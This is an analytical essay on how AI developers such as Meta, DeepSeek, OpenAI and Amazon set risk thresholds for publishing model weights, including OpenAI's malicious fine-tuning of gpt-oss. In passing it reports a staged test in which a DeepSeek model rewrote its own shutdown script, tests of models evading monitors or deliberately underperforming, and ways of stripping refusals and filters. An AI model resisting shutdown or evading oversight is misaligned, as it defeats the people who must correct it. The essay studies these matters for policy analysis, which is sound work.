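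Much therefore depends on which safeguards Meta accepts as sufficient, and one of its examples is not reassuring. For biological weapons, Meta uses a test of dangerous requests called BioTIER, with an illustrative standard that a model should refuse or respond safely to at least 80% of the requests, and to at least 40% when testers use typical methods of getting around its safeguards. By this standard alone, a model could pass while giving unsafe answers to up to 60% of requests that use those methods. Meta adds that it may require higher rates for more capable models or riskier deployments, and that it also considers other evidence. It would need to require higher rates for open weights, since anyone who downloads the model can try again as often as they like.

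Version 2 also covers loss of control, which the 2025 version did not. Meta first tests whether a model can complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, deliberately perform differently in tests, or carry out a second task alongside the one it was given. If the model can do any of these, Meta gives it harder tests, such as evading the systems that monitor it.

Some of the older scenarios are broader too. In 2025, Meta's scenario for a corporate break-in required the AI to defeat a fully patched network with state-of-the-art protection. In the 2026 revision, the network needs only security typical of its kind. However, the attack must now also cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, while in 2025 it was enough to hold the company to ransom or steal its most important secrets. Meta also lists nuclear and radiological weapons and AI-controlled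 machinery as emerging risks, but sets no thresholds for them.

The revision probably makes it easier for a model to reach one of the upper tiers, but makes it less clear what Meta must do when that happens. It seems to tighten the rules for open releases modestly, since more models should need safeguards before publication, and those safeguards must still reduce the risk to moderate. The effect on development is harder to judge, because Meta now has a much better reason to restrict it but is no longer plainly required to stop.

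### From Muse Spark to Muse Spark Open

Meta introduced Muse, its new series of models, in the same week as version 2. The first model, Muse Spark, was closed. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the remaining risk acceptable for use within Meta AI, the company's assistant. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version that reasons for longer and uses several AI agents at once. It concluded that this version was "moderate or lower" when deployed within Meta AI. Both conclusions are tied to that deployment, so neither would justify publishing the weights.

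A later model, Muse Spark 1.1, reached the high tier. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 9, 2026), Meta could not rule out that, before safeguards, the model was high-risk in cybersecurity and in chemistry and biology. It rated the model moderate or lower for loss of control. Meta released the model after adding several layers of safeguards and concluding that they had reduced the risk to moderate or lower in every area. It might have made the same decision under the 2025 version, since "Do not release" applied only until safeguards had lowered the risk.

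In August Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model. Five days later it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model, under a permissive licence. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) scores Glimmer at 35 and Muse Spark 1.2 at 57 on an index of benchmarks. Glimmer may not have needed a rating, because Meta's framework covers only models that are likely to be especially capable in one of its risk areas or that took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

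Meta had reasons besides safety to publish a small model. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, interpreted the move as a way for Meta to distribute its AI on hardware it does not control. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has also argued for openness on principle. His essay *The Future is for Everyone* rejected the idea that only an extreme concentration of power could make AI safe, and called for a balance of power instead. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported that he wants American open models to be the best in the world. These goals give Meta a strong incentive to find its models safe enough to publish. Patience also reported that Meta had announced an independent board structure to govern model releases. The board could counter that incentive if it can overrule Meta's executives.

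Meta had promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2 as well. In early September it still planned to do so but had not decided whether to publish the newer Muse Spark 1.3, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Meta released the weights of 1.2 on October 15 under the name Muse Spark Open, as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta considered this model less capable than Muse Wonder, which it had released earlier that week.

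The release of Muse Spark Open is the most informative test of the framework so far. If Muse Spark 1.2 was at least as capable as 1.1, it probably also reached the high tier before safeguards. Meta would then have needed safeguards that reduced the risk to moderate even against people who can retrain the model. Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had given the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model met the thresholds "our framework requires for release".

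Meta's tests may have shown that even a retrained copy would not substantially contribute to a catastrophe, in which case the model would not need durable safeguards. If Meta relied on the extra safety training to lower the model from high to moderate risk, its case would be much weaker, because fine-tuning can usually undo such training. Meta did not say in its announcement which of these applied. It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon". It also called the framework the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", a name that does not appear in version 2, so Meta may have revised its rules again before the release.

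## Separate approval for hosted service and for open weights at DeepSeek and others

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, assesses each way of releasing a model separately, as Meta does. It then compares the model with those other developers have already released, and sets stricter conditions for publishing the weights if the model does well. DeepSeek's release threshold therefore moves whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

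DeepSeek set this out on December 3, 2026, in a 12-page summary of an internal policy. The company had previously assessed the frontier risks of its models quietly and not published the results, according to a newspaper report relayed by Chang and Hsiao in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. The summary was gone from DeepSeek's website by December 4, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), which worked from copies that social media users had saved. The article gives no reason for the removal, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek has dropped the policy, is revising it or has only taken down the document.

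### Two channels and four kinds of danger

DeepSeek requires one approval to host a model on its website and API and another to release the model's weights. A model it has cleared for hosting therefore does not automatically qualify for download (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026).

For both hosted service and open weights, DeepSeek considers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or a few people who make very important decisions. Loss of control includes models copying or improving themselves, seeking power or resisting changes to their goals. DeepSeek rates each model separately in each domain and ignores the model's overall ranking, according to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, an article in the Beijing News. A model that is mediocre overall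 can therefore receive the strictest rating if it is very good at hacking.

DeepSeek's testers assess what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), published by the business outlet Yicai, reports that they assess tendencies because DeepSeek considers a model that can deceive people less worrying if it shows no inclination to. This is reasonable for a hosted model but less reassuring for open weights, because someone who downloads the model can train that inclination into it.

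The answer to the safeguards question depends heavily on whether a model is offered as a hosted service or as open weights. DeepSeek's filters run on its own servers and don't come with downloaded weights, so for every model it plans to publish, it runs the tests in all four domains with the filters off.

About a week before the policy, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published an evaluation in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. According to ChinaTechNews, it did so 40% of the time without DeepSeek's filters and 12% of the time with them. The test was staged, so it doesn't show how often the model would do this in ordinary use. But a decision about open weights should be based on the 40% rate, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filters.

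Even the test without filters may be too mild. Meta also fine-tunes a model before releasing it openly, but press accounts of DeepSeek's test mention only the removal of filters. If DeepSeek does no fine-tuning, it will underestimate what a skilled attacker could do with the weights.

### The conditions at each tier

DeepSeek compares each candidate with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the world's leading models that outsiders can use only through a controlled service. It uses the comparison to assign the candidate a tier, L1, L2 or L3, for each risk domain. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an article by the technology site Zhidx, gives the fullest description of the conditions. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* adds that a committee must approve open weights at L3 as well as L2.

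| Tier | How the model compares in one risk domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | It passes the usual safety assessment, including the test without filters |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but weaker than the leading closed models | DeepSeek carries out a red-line analysis, applies its safeguards strictly, preferring those that survive publication, and considers releasing the model in stages; the ethics committee approves |
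| L3 | At least as strong as the leading closed models | A red-line analysis finds a sufficient safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally; the ethics committee approves |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. The red-line analysis estimates how close the model would come to that level after release, with whatever safeguards still work. At L3, the risk must stay below the red line by a margin that allows for error. DeepSeek has not said how wide that margin must be, and it relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits. It has not promised to publish its full analysis for L3 models. The documentation published with the model would include a summary of the assessment results and the reasons for release, but it might not include the size of the margin.

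The ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them. These precautions are sensible, but the people who approve a release still work for the company that wants to release the model, and some of them build or sell its products. 刘 doubts that companies will reliably keep such safety promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

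The L3 condition restricts only open weights. DeepSeek could host an L3 model if its filters and other safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable. If it judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it can suspend the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

### Whether DeepSeek would ever stop development

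DeepSeek assesses models during training as well as before release. 观察者网 reports that if the results are worse than expected, the company looks for the cause and then adjusts the training data, the training method or its detection tools. None of these three responses requires DeepSeek to stop training, and press accounts describe no tier at which development must stop.

So DeepSeek appears to have a release threshold (*R*) but no development threshold (*D*), which means the gap has no upper end. DeepSeek could continue to develop a model, however dangerous it became, as long as it did not release it. DeepSeek published only a summary of its internal policy, so the full version may contain a stricter rule.

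According to 程, the policy also applies only to hosting and publishing, not to internal deployment. This fits poorly with DeepSeek's own list of dangers, because a model could improve itself or build other AI systems inside the company before anyone has to decide whether to release it. DeepSeek does promise to protect its weights against theft, which reduces one risk of keeping a dangerous model.

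### How an unchanged model moves from L3 to L1

Most other developers define their thresholds by what a model can do. Every safety policy examined in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by the AI evaluation research organisation METR, set thresholds for capabilities such as helping with biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. A model that crosses such a threshold stays above it until someone changes the model or the threshold. DeepSeek's tiers are relative, so other companies' actions can change a model's tier.

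Let *s* be a model's capability in one domain, *O* the capability of the strongest open-weight model and *F* that of the leading closed models. As long as *O* is lower than *F*, the tiers are:

- L1 if *s* < *O*
- L2 if *O* ≤ *s* < *F*
- L3 if *s* ≥ *F*

The model's capability *s* is fixed once training ends. *O* can rise but rarely falls, because nobody can recall published weights, and *F* rises as the leading companies release better models. A finished model therefore tends to move to lower tiers over time.

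Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model in December 2026 that scores 70 on a test of hacking ability. The scores and future dates here are invented, and DeepSeek's experts would consider more than one test.

| Date | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed models | DeepSeek's model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 55 | 68 | 70 | L3 |
| March 2027 | 66 | 80 | 70 | L2 |
| June 2027 | 75 | 90 | 70 | L1 |

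In December, DeepSeek may publish its model's weights only if it can show a safety margin. By June, a competitor has published a model that scores 75, so DeepSeek's model needs only the usual assessment, even though an attacker could do as much with it in December.

Real reference points can move this fast. On August 28, 2026, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, up from its predecessor's 24.4. If no other open-weight model had scored higher than either, a model scoring 40 would have dropped from L2 (or even L3) to L1 that day.

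### Marginal risk, and why it may not be enough

The argument for relative tiers is that a release should count as dangerous only to the extent that it adds to the danger. A criminal who can already download a model scoring 75 gains little from one that scores 70. If DeepSeek withheld the weaker model, it would prevent very little crime, and researchers and companies would lose a model they could study and run on their own computers. Defenders would also lose a model they could use to look for flaws in systems they do not want to expose to an outside service. DeepSeek counts this use among the benefits of publishing.

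OpenAI has also compared one of its own open models with existing ones, and Meta's 2025 definitions let a model move to a lower tier once a competitor had published an equally capable one. DeepSeek has made this comparison much more explicit by using it to define its tiers.

The main objection is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose every new open-weight model is 10% more capable than the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds only a little to what is already available. But after eight steps, open-weight models are more than twice as capable as at the start (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), and nobody has decided whether the total increase was acceptable.

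DeepSeek has two answers to the problem of a rising open-weight baseline. According to 程, it records a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution, although it isn't clear whether a large cumulative contribution could block a release. The red-line analysis is the better answer. If DeepSeek sets its red lines by the harm a model could do, they don't move when competitors publish stronger models. Only a model stronger than every existing open-weight model can raise the baseline, and DeepSeek must carry out this analysis for any such model because it falls in L2 or L3.

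Other companies can raise the L1 threshold by releasing stronger open-weight models, and they need not follow DeepSeek's rules. For example, a careless developer might publish a model that can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. If DeepSeek had a slightly weaker model that could do the same, that model would be L1 because it is below the strongest open-weight model. The published conditions for L1 do not include a red-line analysis, although the usual assessment might still catch the problem. DeepSeek could fix this fairly easily by also analysing L1 models whenever the strongest open-weight model might have crossed a red line.

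A defender of relative tiers could reply that the more dangerous model is already public, and holding back the weaker one would not retrieve it. This is a strong reply if the two models are close substitutes, but often they won't be. The weaker one might run on much cheaper hardware, be easier to fine-tune, or work better in the attacker's language. It might also be better at one step of making a weapon, despite scoring lower on the tests overall. DeepSeek would have to show that its model adds little in practice, and a lower score is only part of the evidence for that.

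If every developer measures itself against the others, the least cautious one sets the level at which everyone else's checks begin. Strict fixed limits would not stop that developer either, and they might drive users to its models. But they would keep other developers from using its bad decision to justify their own. This matters because each additional model with a dangerous ability makes that ability a little easier to obtain.

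Marginal risk is a weaker justification for using the leading closed models as DeepSeek's upper reference point. When OpenAI or Anthropic improves a hosted model, the company's safeguards still restrict how criminals can use it. Yet the improvement can move a DeepSeek model from L3 to L2, where DeepSeek no longer needs to show a safety margin. One possible reason to allow this is that defenders may be able to use the better closed model to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them with the open one. That helps only if the defenders have access to the closed model and enough time to fix the flaws. It also helps much less in biology, where defenders can't fix human vulnerabilities with a software update.

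The relative tiers work best for deciding which models need a thorough examination. At L1, DeepSeek partly uses them as a reason to skip that examination, and they work badly for that purpose.

### The zones and red lines of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

DeepSeek took its red lines from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, version 2.0, by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to the news site Guancha (观察者网), DeepSeek has five kinds of red line across four domains, and each depends on the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the abilities that make the harm possible.

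This way of describing danger fits DeepSeek's separate treatment of hosted service and open weights. Publishing a model's weights doesn't change its abilities, but it does change the deployment environment and adds threats from people DeepSeek would otherwise have blocked. A model that crosses no red line as a hosted service might therefore cross one if DeepSeek published its weights.

The first version of the framework, from July 2025, also divided risk into three zones. In the green zone, a developer could deploy a model as usual and keep monitoring it. The yellow zone began at a "yellow line", an early warning that a model was developing dangerous abilities, and required stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. The red zone lay beyond the red line and required the developer to suspend deployment, development or both.

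These zones are absolute, so a competitor's release does not move a model from yellow to green, although it might change the threats that the developer has to consider. Crossing a red line could also mean halting development, a provision that DeepSeek's published rules seem to lack. DeepSeek appears to have borrowed the red lines only to decide what it may release.

However, the zones have their own weakness, because a developer that may suspend "development and/or deployment" can choose to suspend only deployment. The first version therefore allowed a company to stop training but did not clearly specify when it must.

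### Thinking Machines and the most open option

The American company Thinking Machines Lab decides on releases step by step, without tiers. At each step, it chooses the most open form of release that the evidence supports, and it uses what it learns to decide on the next one. It explained this approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* in July 2026, after publishing the weights of two language models, Inkling and Inkling-Small.

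A company might first give a strong model to vetted defenders or offer it through a monitored API. It might then let customers fine-tune the model on its servers, and release the weights later. These stages are partly meant to give other people time to prepare. Defenders need to work with a capable model to learn how to protect themselves from it, but anyone else with access could misuse it. Thinking Machines Lab adds that the stages must not take too long, because AI improves so quickly that the lessons would soon be out of date.

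Inkling was not among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether releasing its weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company ran its own tests, commissioned four outside organisations to look for problems, and fine-tuned the model to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. In the company's own tests, Inkling's results were similar to those of other open-weight models. DeepSeek would probably have placed such a model in L1 or at the lower end of L2.

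Thinking Machines Lab called a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, its ease of customisation or its accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. This is the right test for the L1 problem because it checks whether two models really are substitutes.

Like DeepSeek, Thinking Machines Lab accepts that a model it withholds today may become safe to publish later. Its main reason is that it expects the risk to fall as defences improve, for instance when organisations repair the flaws that the model could exploit. DeepSeek's tiers, by contrast, can fall merely because someone has published a stronger model. The world may then have become more dangerous, even though one additional release makes less difference.

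The disadvantage is that outsiders have few commitments to hold the company to. It has set no capability level at which it would refuse to publish, and it decides for itself what the evidence supports. DeepSeek at least specifies the comparisons in advance in its rules, so outsiders can judge for themselves which tier a model belongs in. Thinking Machines Lab also wrote only about release and did not say when it would stop training a model.

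### Which other developers have such a rule

Few developers approve open-weight releases separately from hosted services. ChinaTechNews describes DeepSeek's policy as the first in China designed specifically for open-weight releases, which implies that Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had no such policy.

Z.ai comes closest to approving hosted service and open weights separately. Some of its employees co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, and the company released GLM-5.3 in stages. But their co-authorship does not commit Z.ai to the framework, and we can't predict how it will handle its next release from a single cautious one.

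Alibaba and Tencent, another large Chinese technology company, recently said they would reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models to make open releases safer, according to 观察者网. This could lower the risk considerably if the abilities are hard to restore. But neither company is reported to have said how much hacking ability would rule out an open release, so this is not a release threshold. Moonshot does not appear to have published a threshold either.

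Outside China, Amazon and Nvidia have general safety frameworks for their most capable models, but neither appears to have a separate threshold for publishing weights. The same seems to be true of Mistral, a French developer that has published many open-weight models. These companies may well have separate thresholds internally, but without a published rule, outsiders cannot predict which models a company would host but not release, or check afterwards whether it kept to its own limits.

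## How developers of closed models decide on an open-weight release

OpenAI has not published a threshold for open weights either, but it has explained in detail how it decided on one release. In August 2025 the company, which normally offers its models only as hosted services, published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller needs only 16 gigabytes, which many home computers have.

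### Staying below High in an attacker's hands

OpenAI first ran its usual tests on gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two models. The model was below High, the lower of the two levels in the company's Preparedness Framework, in all three categories. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), because the company planned to publish the weights, it then asked two more questions. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the dangerous biological abilities of open models in general. OpenAI answered no to both, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed that the fine-tuned model had stayed below High.

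On July 17, 2025, less than three weeks before it published gpt-oss, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product that it treated as High in biology. OpenAI could offer the product despite this rating, provided that it had strong enough safeguards. gpt-oss, by contrast, had to stay below High even if an attacker retrained it.

OpenAI did not make this a general promise never to publish a High model's weights. But its framework leaves little room for such a release, because downloaders can remove most of the safeguards that a High model needs. OpenAI has since released a hosted model even further above this limit, Astra, which it had rated Critical.

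### How OpenAI tried to make its own model dangerous

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call OpenAI's method malicious fine-tuning. They imitated an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They also used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which outsiders do not have.

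The team trained the model to stop refusing by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it answered general science questions about as well as before.

The researchers also trained two specialist versions. They taught the biology version to search the web while it worked and trained it on public and internal biology questions. Because early trials had shown that the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, they had o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 hacking puzzles and kept a set of professional-level puzzles for the final test. This version could also search the web, except for sites with published solutions.

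They compared the results with o3's, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. In biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to estimate what an attacker could get from a hosted model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. They also tested three Chinese open-weight models in biology: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

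| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b against the experts | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on the stages of a biological attack | About 20% | Above | Lower | About the same |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that few people write down | 63% for a strong expert; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
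| ProtocolQA: errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Professional hacking puzzles | No expert score | – | 3 points lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on five simulated networks, without hints | No expert score | – | Both 0% | Not compared |

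SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

### How far the results support the release

Fine-tuning greatly raised the model's biology scores, partly because the model stopped refusing. The released version scored zero on the long questions about biological attacks, while the fine-tuned one beat the experts. If OpenAI had tested only the version it planned to publish, it would have badly underestimated what an attacker could do with it.

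In cybersecurity, fine-tuning hardly helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early. An attacker could compensate by trying again many times, so the researchers estimated how the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts, *k*:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

Here *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α adjusts for repeated attempts often failing for the same reasons. By this estimate, the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone looking for flaws in open-source code on their own computer could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on another company's network probably could not.

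These results are good evidence that gpt-oss was no more capable than o3 overall, but weaker evidence that it was safely below High, because o3 was itself close to that level. METR (2025) explains that o3 had beaten the expert score in all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, which tests how well a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. The conclusion that gpt-oss was below High therefore depended heavily on that skill. OpenAI reduced its reliance on a single test by adding TroubleshootingBench, where both models also fell short of the experts.

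Eric Wallace, one of the researchers, said the aim was to estimate "a rough 'upper bound'" on the harm attackers could do, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But his team acknowledges that the true limit could be higher. It used small training sets, gave the model fairly simple tools, and did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Restoring them might not help an attacker much, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that filtering. A more lasting problem is that attackers will find better ways to fine-tune models, and the weights will still be available when they do.

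The comparison with other open-weight models probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, because the researchers did not fine-tune its competitors, but this errs on the side of caution. The comparison with o3 needs more care. Only o3 is hosted, so equal scores do not mean the two models are equally dangerous.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. They received an early draft of the paper and details of the training data, and could question the researchers for an hour. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent.

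Some of the changes were substantial. OpenAI added training data on errors in laboratory procedures, created TroubleshootingBench, and updated an old virology test. It also reported how often a model failed because it refused and how often it failed because it lacked the ability.

OpenAI rejected a proposal to drop ProtocolQA from the tests that determine whether a model is rated High. A reviewer had objected that the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that it measures something the other tests do not, which is a fair reason to keep it. But ProtocolQA was also the only test on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so dropping it might have brought both o3 and gpt-oss closer to a High rating.

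METR made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI would consider only proposals about testing that it could carry out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea, or about attackers with more resources than the paper assumed. It also did not ask about a biology company that retrains the model heavily for legitimate purposes and then publishes the result. This last omission is significant because people who could not afford such training could download the retrained model.

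METR also asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. The reviewers could therefore help improve how OpenAI measured gpt-oss, but could not check the thresholds. The reviewers worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, but says it did not change its conclusions.

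### Why the release came later than planned

*OpenAI publishes new open models* (heise online) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2025 that the company's open-weight models needed more safety tests before release. OpenAI had to finish these tests first because it could not withdraw the weights afterwards.

At first, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. While OpenAI was still testing, competitors released stronger models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. It concluded that on most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

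The marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss had therefore fallen without any change to the model, just as a model can drop to a lower tier under DeepSeek's policy. OpenAI's other condition, whether fine-tuning could take gpt-oss to High, did not depend on competing models such as Kimi K2.

### Gemma and Google's Frontier Safety Framework

Google's open-weight Gemma models are based on the technology behind its hosted Gemini models. The paper on the first Gemma models appeared in March 2024, two months before Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, so the framework could not have governed that release. Wallace and colleagues cite the release as an example of the older approach, in which developers estimated the danger of an open release from how often the model refused unsafe requests. OpenAI's test shows why refusal rates are not enough to estimate that danger.

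The framework's security measures imply that later Gemma models would have to stay below the critical capability levels, even without a separate rule for open weights, much as gpt-oss had to stay below High. How strict this limit is in practice depends on whether Google tests only the model it plans to publish or also tries to make it more dangerous, as OpenAI did.

### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon mostly offers its own models, such as the Nova series, as hosted services. Its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* covers severe risks from its most advanced models and sets critical thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. If a model crosses a threshold, Amazon must add safeguards or pause deployment. The company has published assessments of individual models under this framework, including *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*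 (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026).

On December 1, 2026, Amazon published the weights of Ergo, a model for programming and office work. Amazon (2026) justified the release by saying that customers want to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. Customer demand is a good reason to publish a model, but it does not help a developer decide which models are too dangerous to publish.

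Ergo is behind the best hosted models, though not on every test. On Amazon's unpublished programming tasks, it scored 65.4, compared with 85.3 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 80.8 for GPT-6 Astra. It outscored both companies' previous models, Opus 4.8 (40.8) and GPT-5.5 (55.3). On DeepSWE, a public programming test, it scored slightly higher than Opus 5.5 and Astra.

Programming skill overlaps with hacking skill, although programming scores do not show whether Ergo could help someone attack a hospital network or make a biological weapon. Z.ai had delayed publishing GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability, and that model scored only 44.3 on Amazon's programming tasks. Ergo is therefore capable enough to warrant an answer to the question OpenAI asked about gpt-oss, which is how good at hacking the model would become if an attacker trained it for that purpose.

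### Publishing only models that are well behind

A company can easily meet OpenAI's condition by publishing only models much weaker than its best. In general ability, gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini but not to o3, and OpenAI already had the stronger ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI got credit for openness while customers still had to pay for its strongest models. Critics can reasonably add that outside researchers get the least access to the models they most need to examine.

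The reply is that a release threshold is meant to let weaker models through and hold stronger ones back. It would be a poor way to share the best technology widely, but it isn't meant to do that. It also doesn't matter that the company gives up little by following the rule, as long as the models it publishes are below the danger level.

This reply works only if the limit is a fixed level of danger, not a fixed distance behind the company's best model. ChatGPT Agent was High in biology in July 2025. If OpenAI always published models a year behind its best hosted ones, it would have published one with similar biological abilities in July 2026, giving everyone a High model despite the delay. Ergo beats the previous generation of hosted models at programming, which shows that such a delay can be short.

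Wallace and colleagues warned that many small advances in open-weight models could add up to a High or Critical level of capability, and that even small models might reach High if progress continued. Developers would then need to build models that resist harmful fine-tuning, or society would need better protection against biological and cyber attacks.

Without such advances, the models that a company may publish under a fixed limit fall further behind its best every year, and competitors with looser rules attract the users who want open weights. This gives the company a growing incentive to raise the limit. Constantin reported that OpenAI is rewriting the framework under which it judged gpt-oss, which gives it an opportunity to do so. Outsiders would notice such a change more easily if they knew exactly where the limit had been. METR recommends that developers publish their risk thresholds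 and keep them the same across models. If new tests make that impractical, it suggests that developers show any revised thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before they begin testing.

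## Whether irreversibility justifies a stricter threshold for release

OpenAI held gpt-oss to a stricter limit than its hosted ChatGPT Agent. The usual reason for being stricter about open weights is that nobody can recall them. People on both sides of the debate accept this but disagree about what follows from it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) said that release has no "undo" function and that some future models would be too risky to publish, at least at first. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) was much more favourable to openness, but also called release irreversible.

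### The premises

The argument for a stricter release threshold has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can recall weights after a developer has published them.
2. People keep learning what a model can do after its release.
3. The safeguards that a developer runs on its own servers do not travel with the weights.
4. A developer that holds the weights back can still publish them later.
5. Therefore, a developer should bar release at a lower level of risk than the level at which it stops development.

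There is good evidence that people keep learning about a model after its release. In 2023 researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-2, to generate strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. Seger and colleagues report that the same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were private. A test of what LLaMA-2 could do by itself would not have revealed that its weights could help people attack other companies' models.

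The premise about safeguards is truer of filters than of what a developer leaves out of the training data. Anyone could remove the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting one line of code. According to Casper and colleagues, removing whole fields of science from the training data seems to give a model lasting protection, while removing toxic language or narrow topics does not. It is unclear whether this can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

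Kapoor and colleagues rightly warn against assuming that hosted models are safe, since users get around their safeguards too. But a developer that finds such a weakness in a hosted model can fix it for every user at once, which is impossible with open weights.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because none of them is about the risks of development. If a thief copies the weights while the company is still working on the model, nobody can recall those copies either. The argument needs a further premise, that continuing development is less likely than publication to put the weights beyond recall. How much stricter the release threshold should be depends on the size of that difference.

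### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Economists worked out the value of postponing an irreversible choice in two papers. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests.

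An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the expected value of each choice, the probability-weighted average of its possible results. Henry proved that a planner who replaces uncertain outcomes with such averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if the planner does not dislike risk. The averages leave out the value of being able to wait and learn more before choosing.

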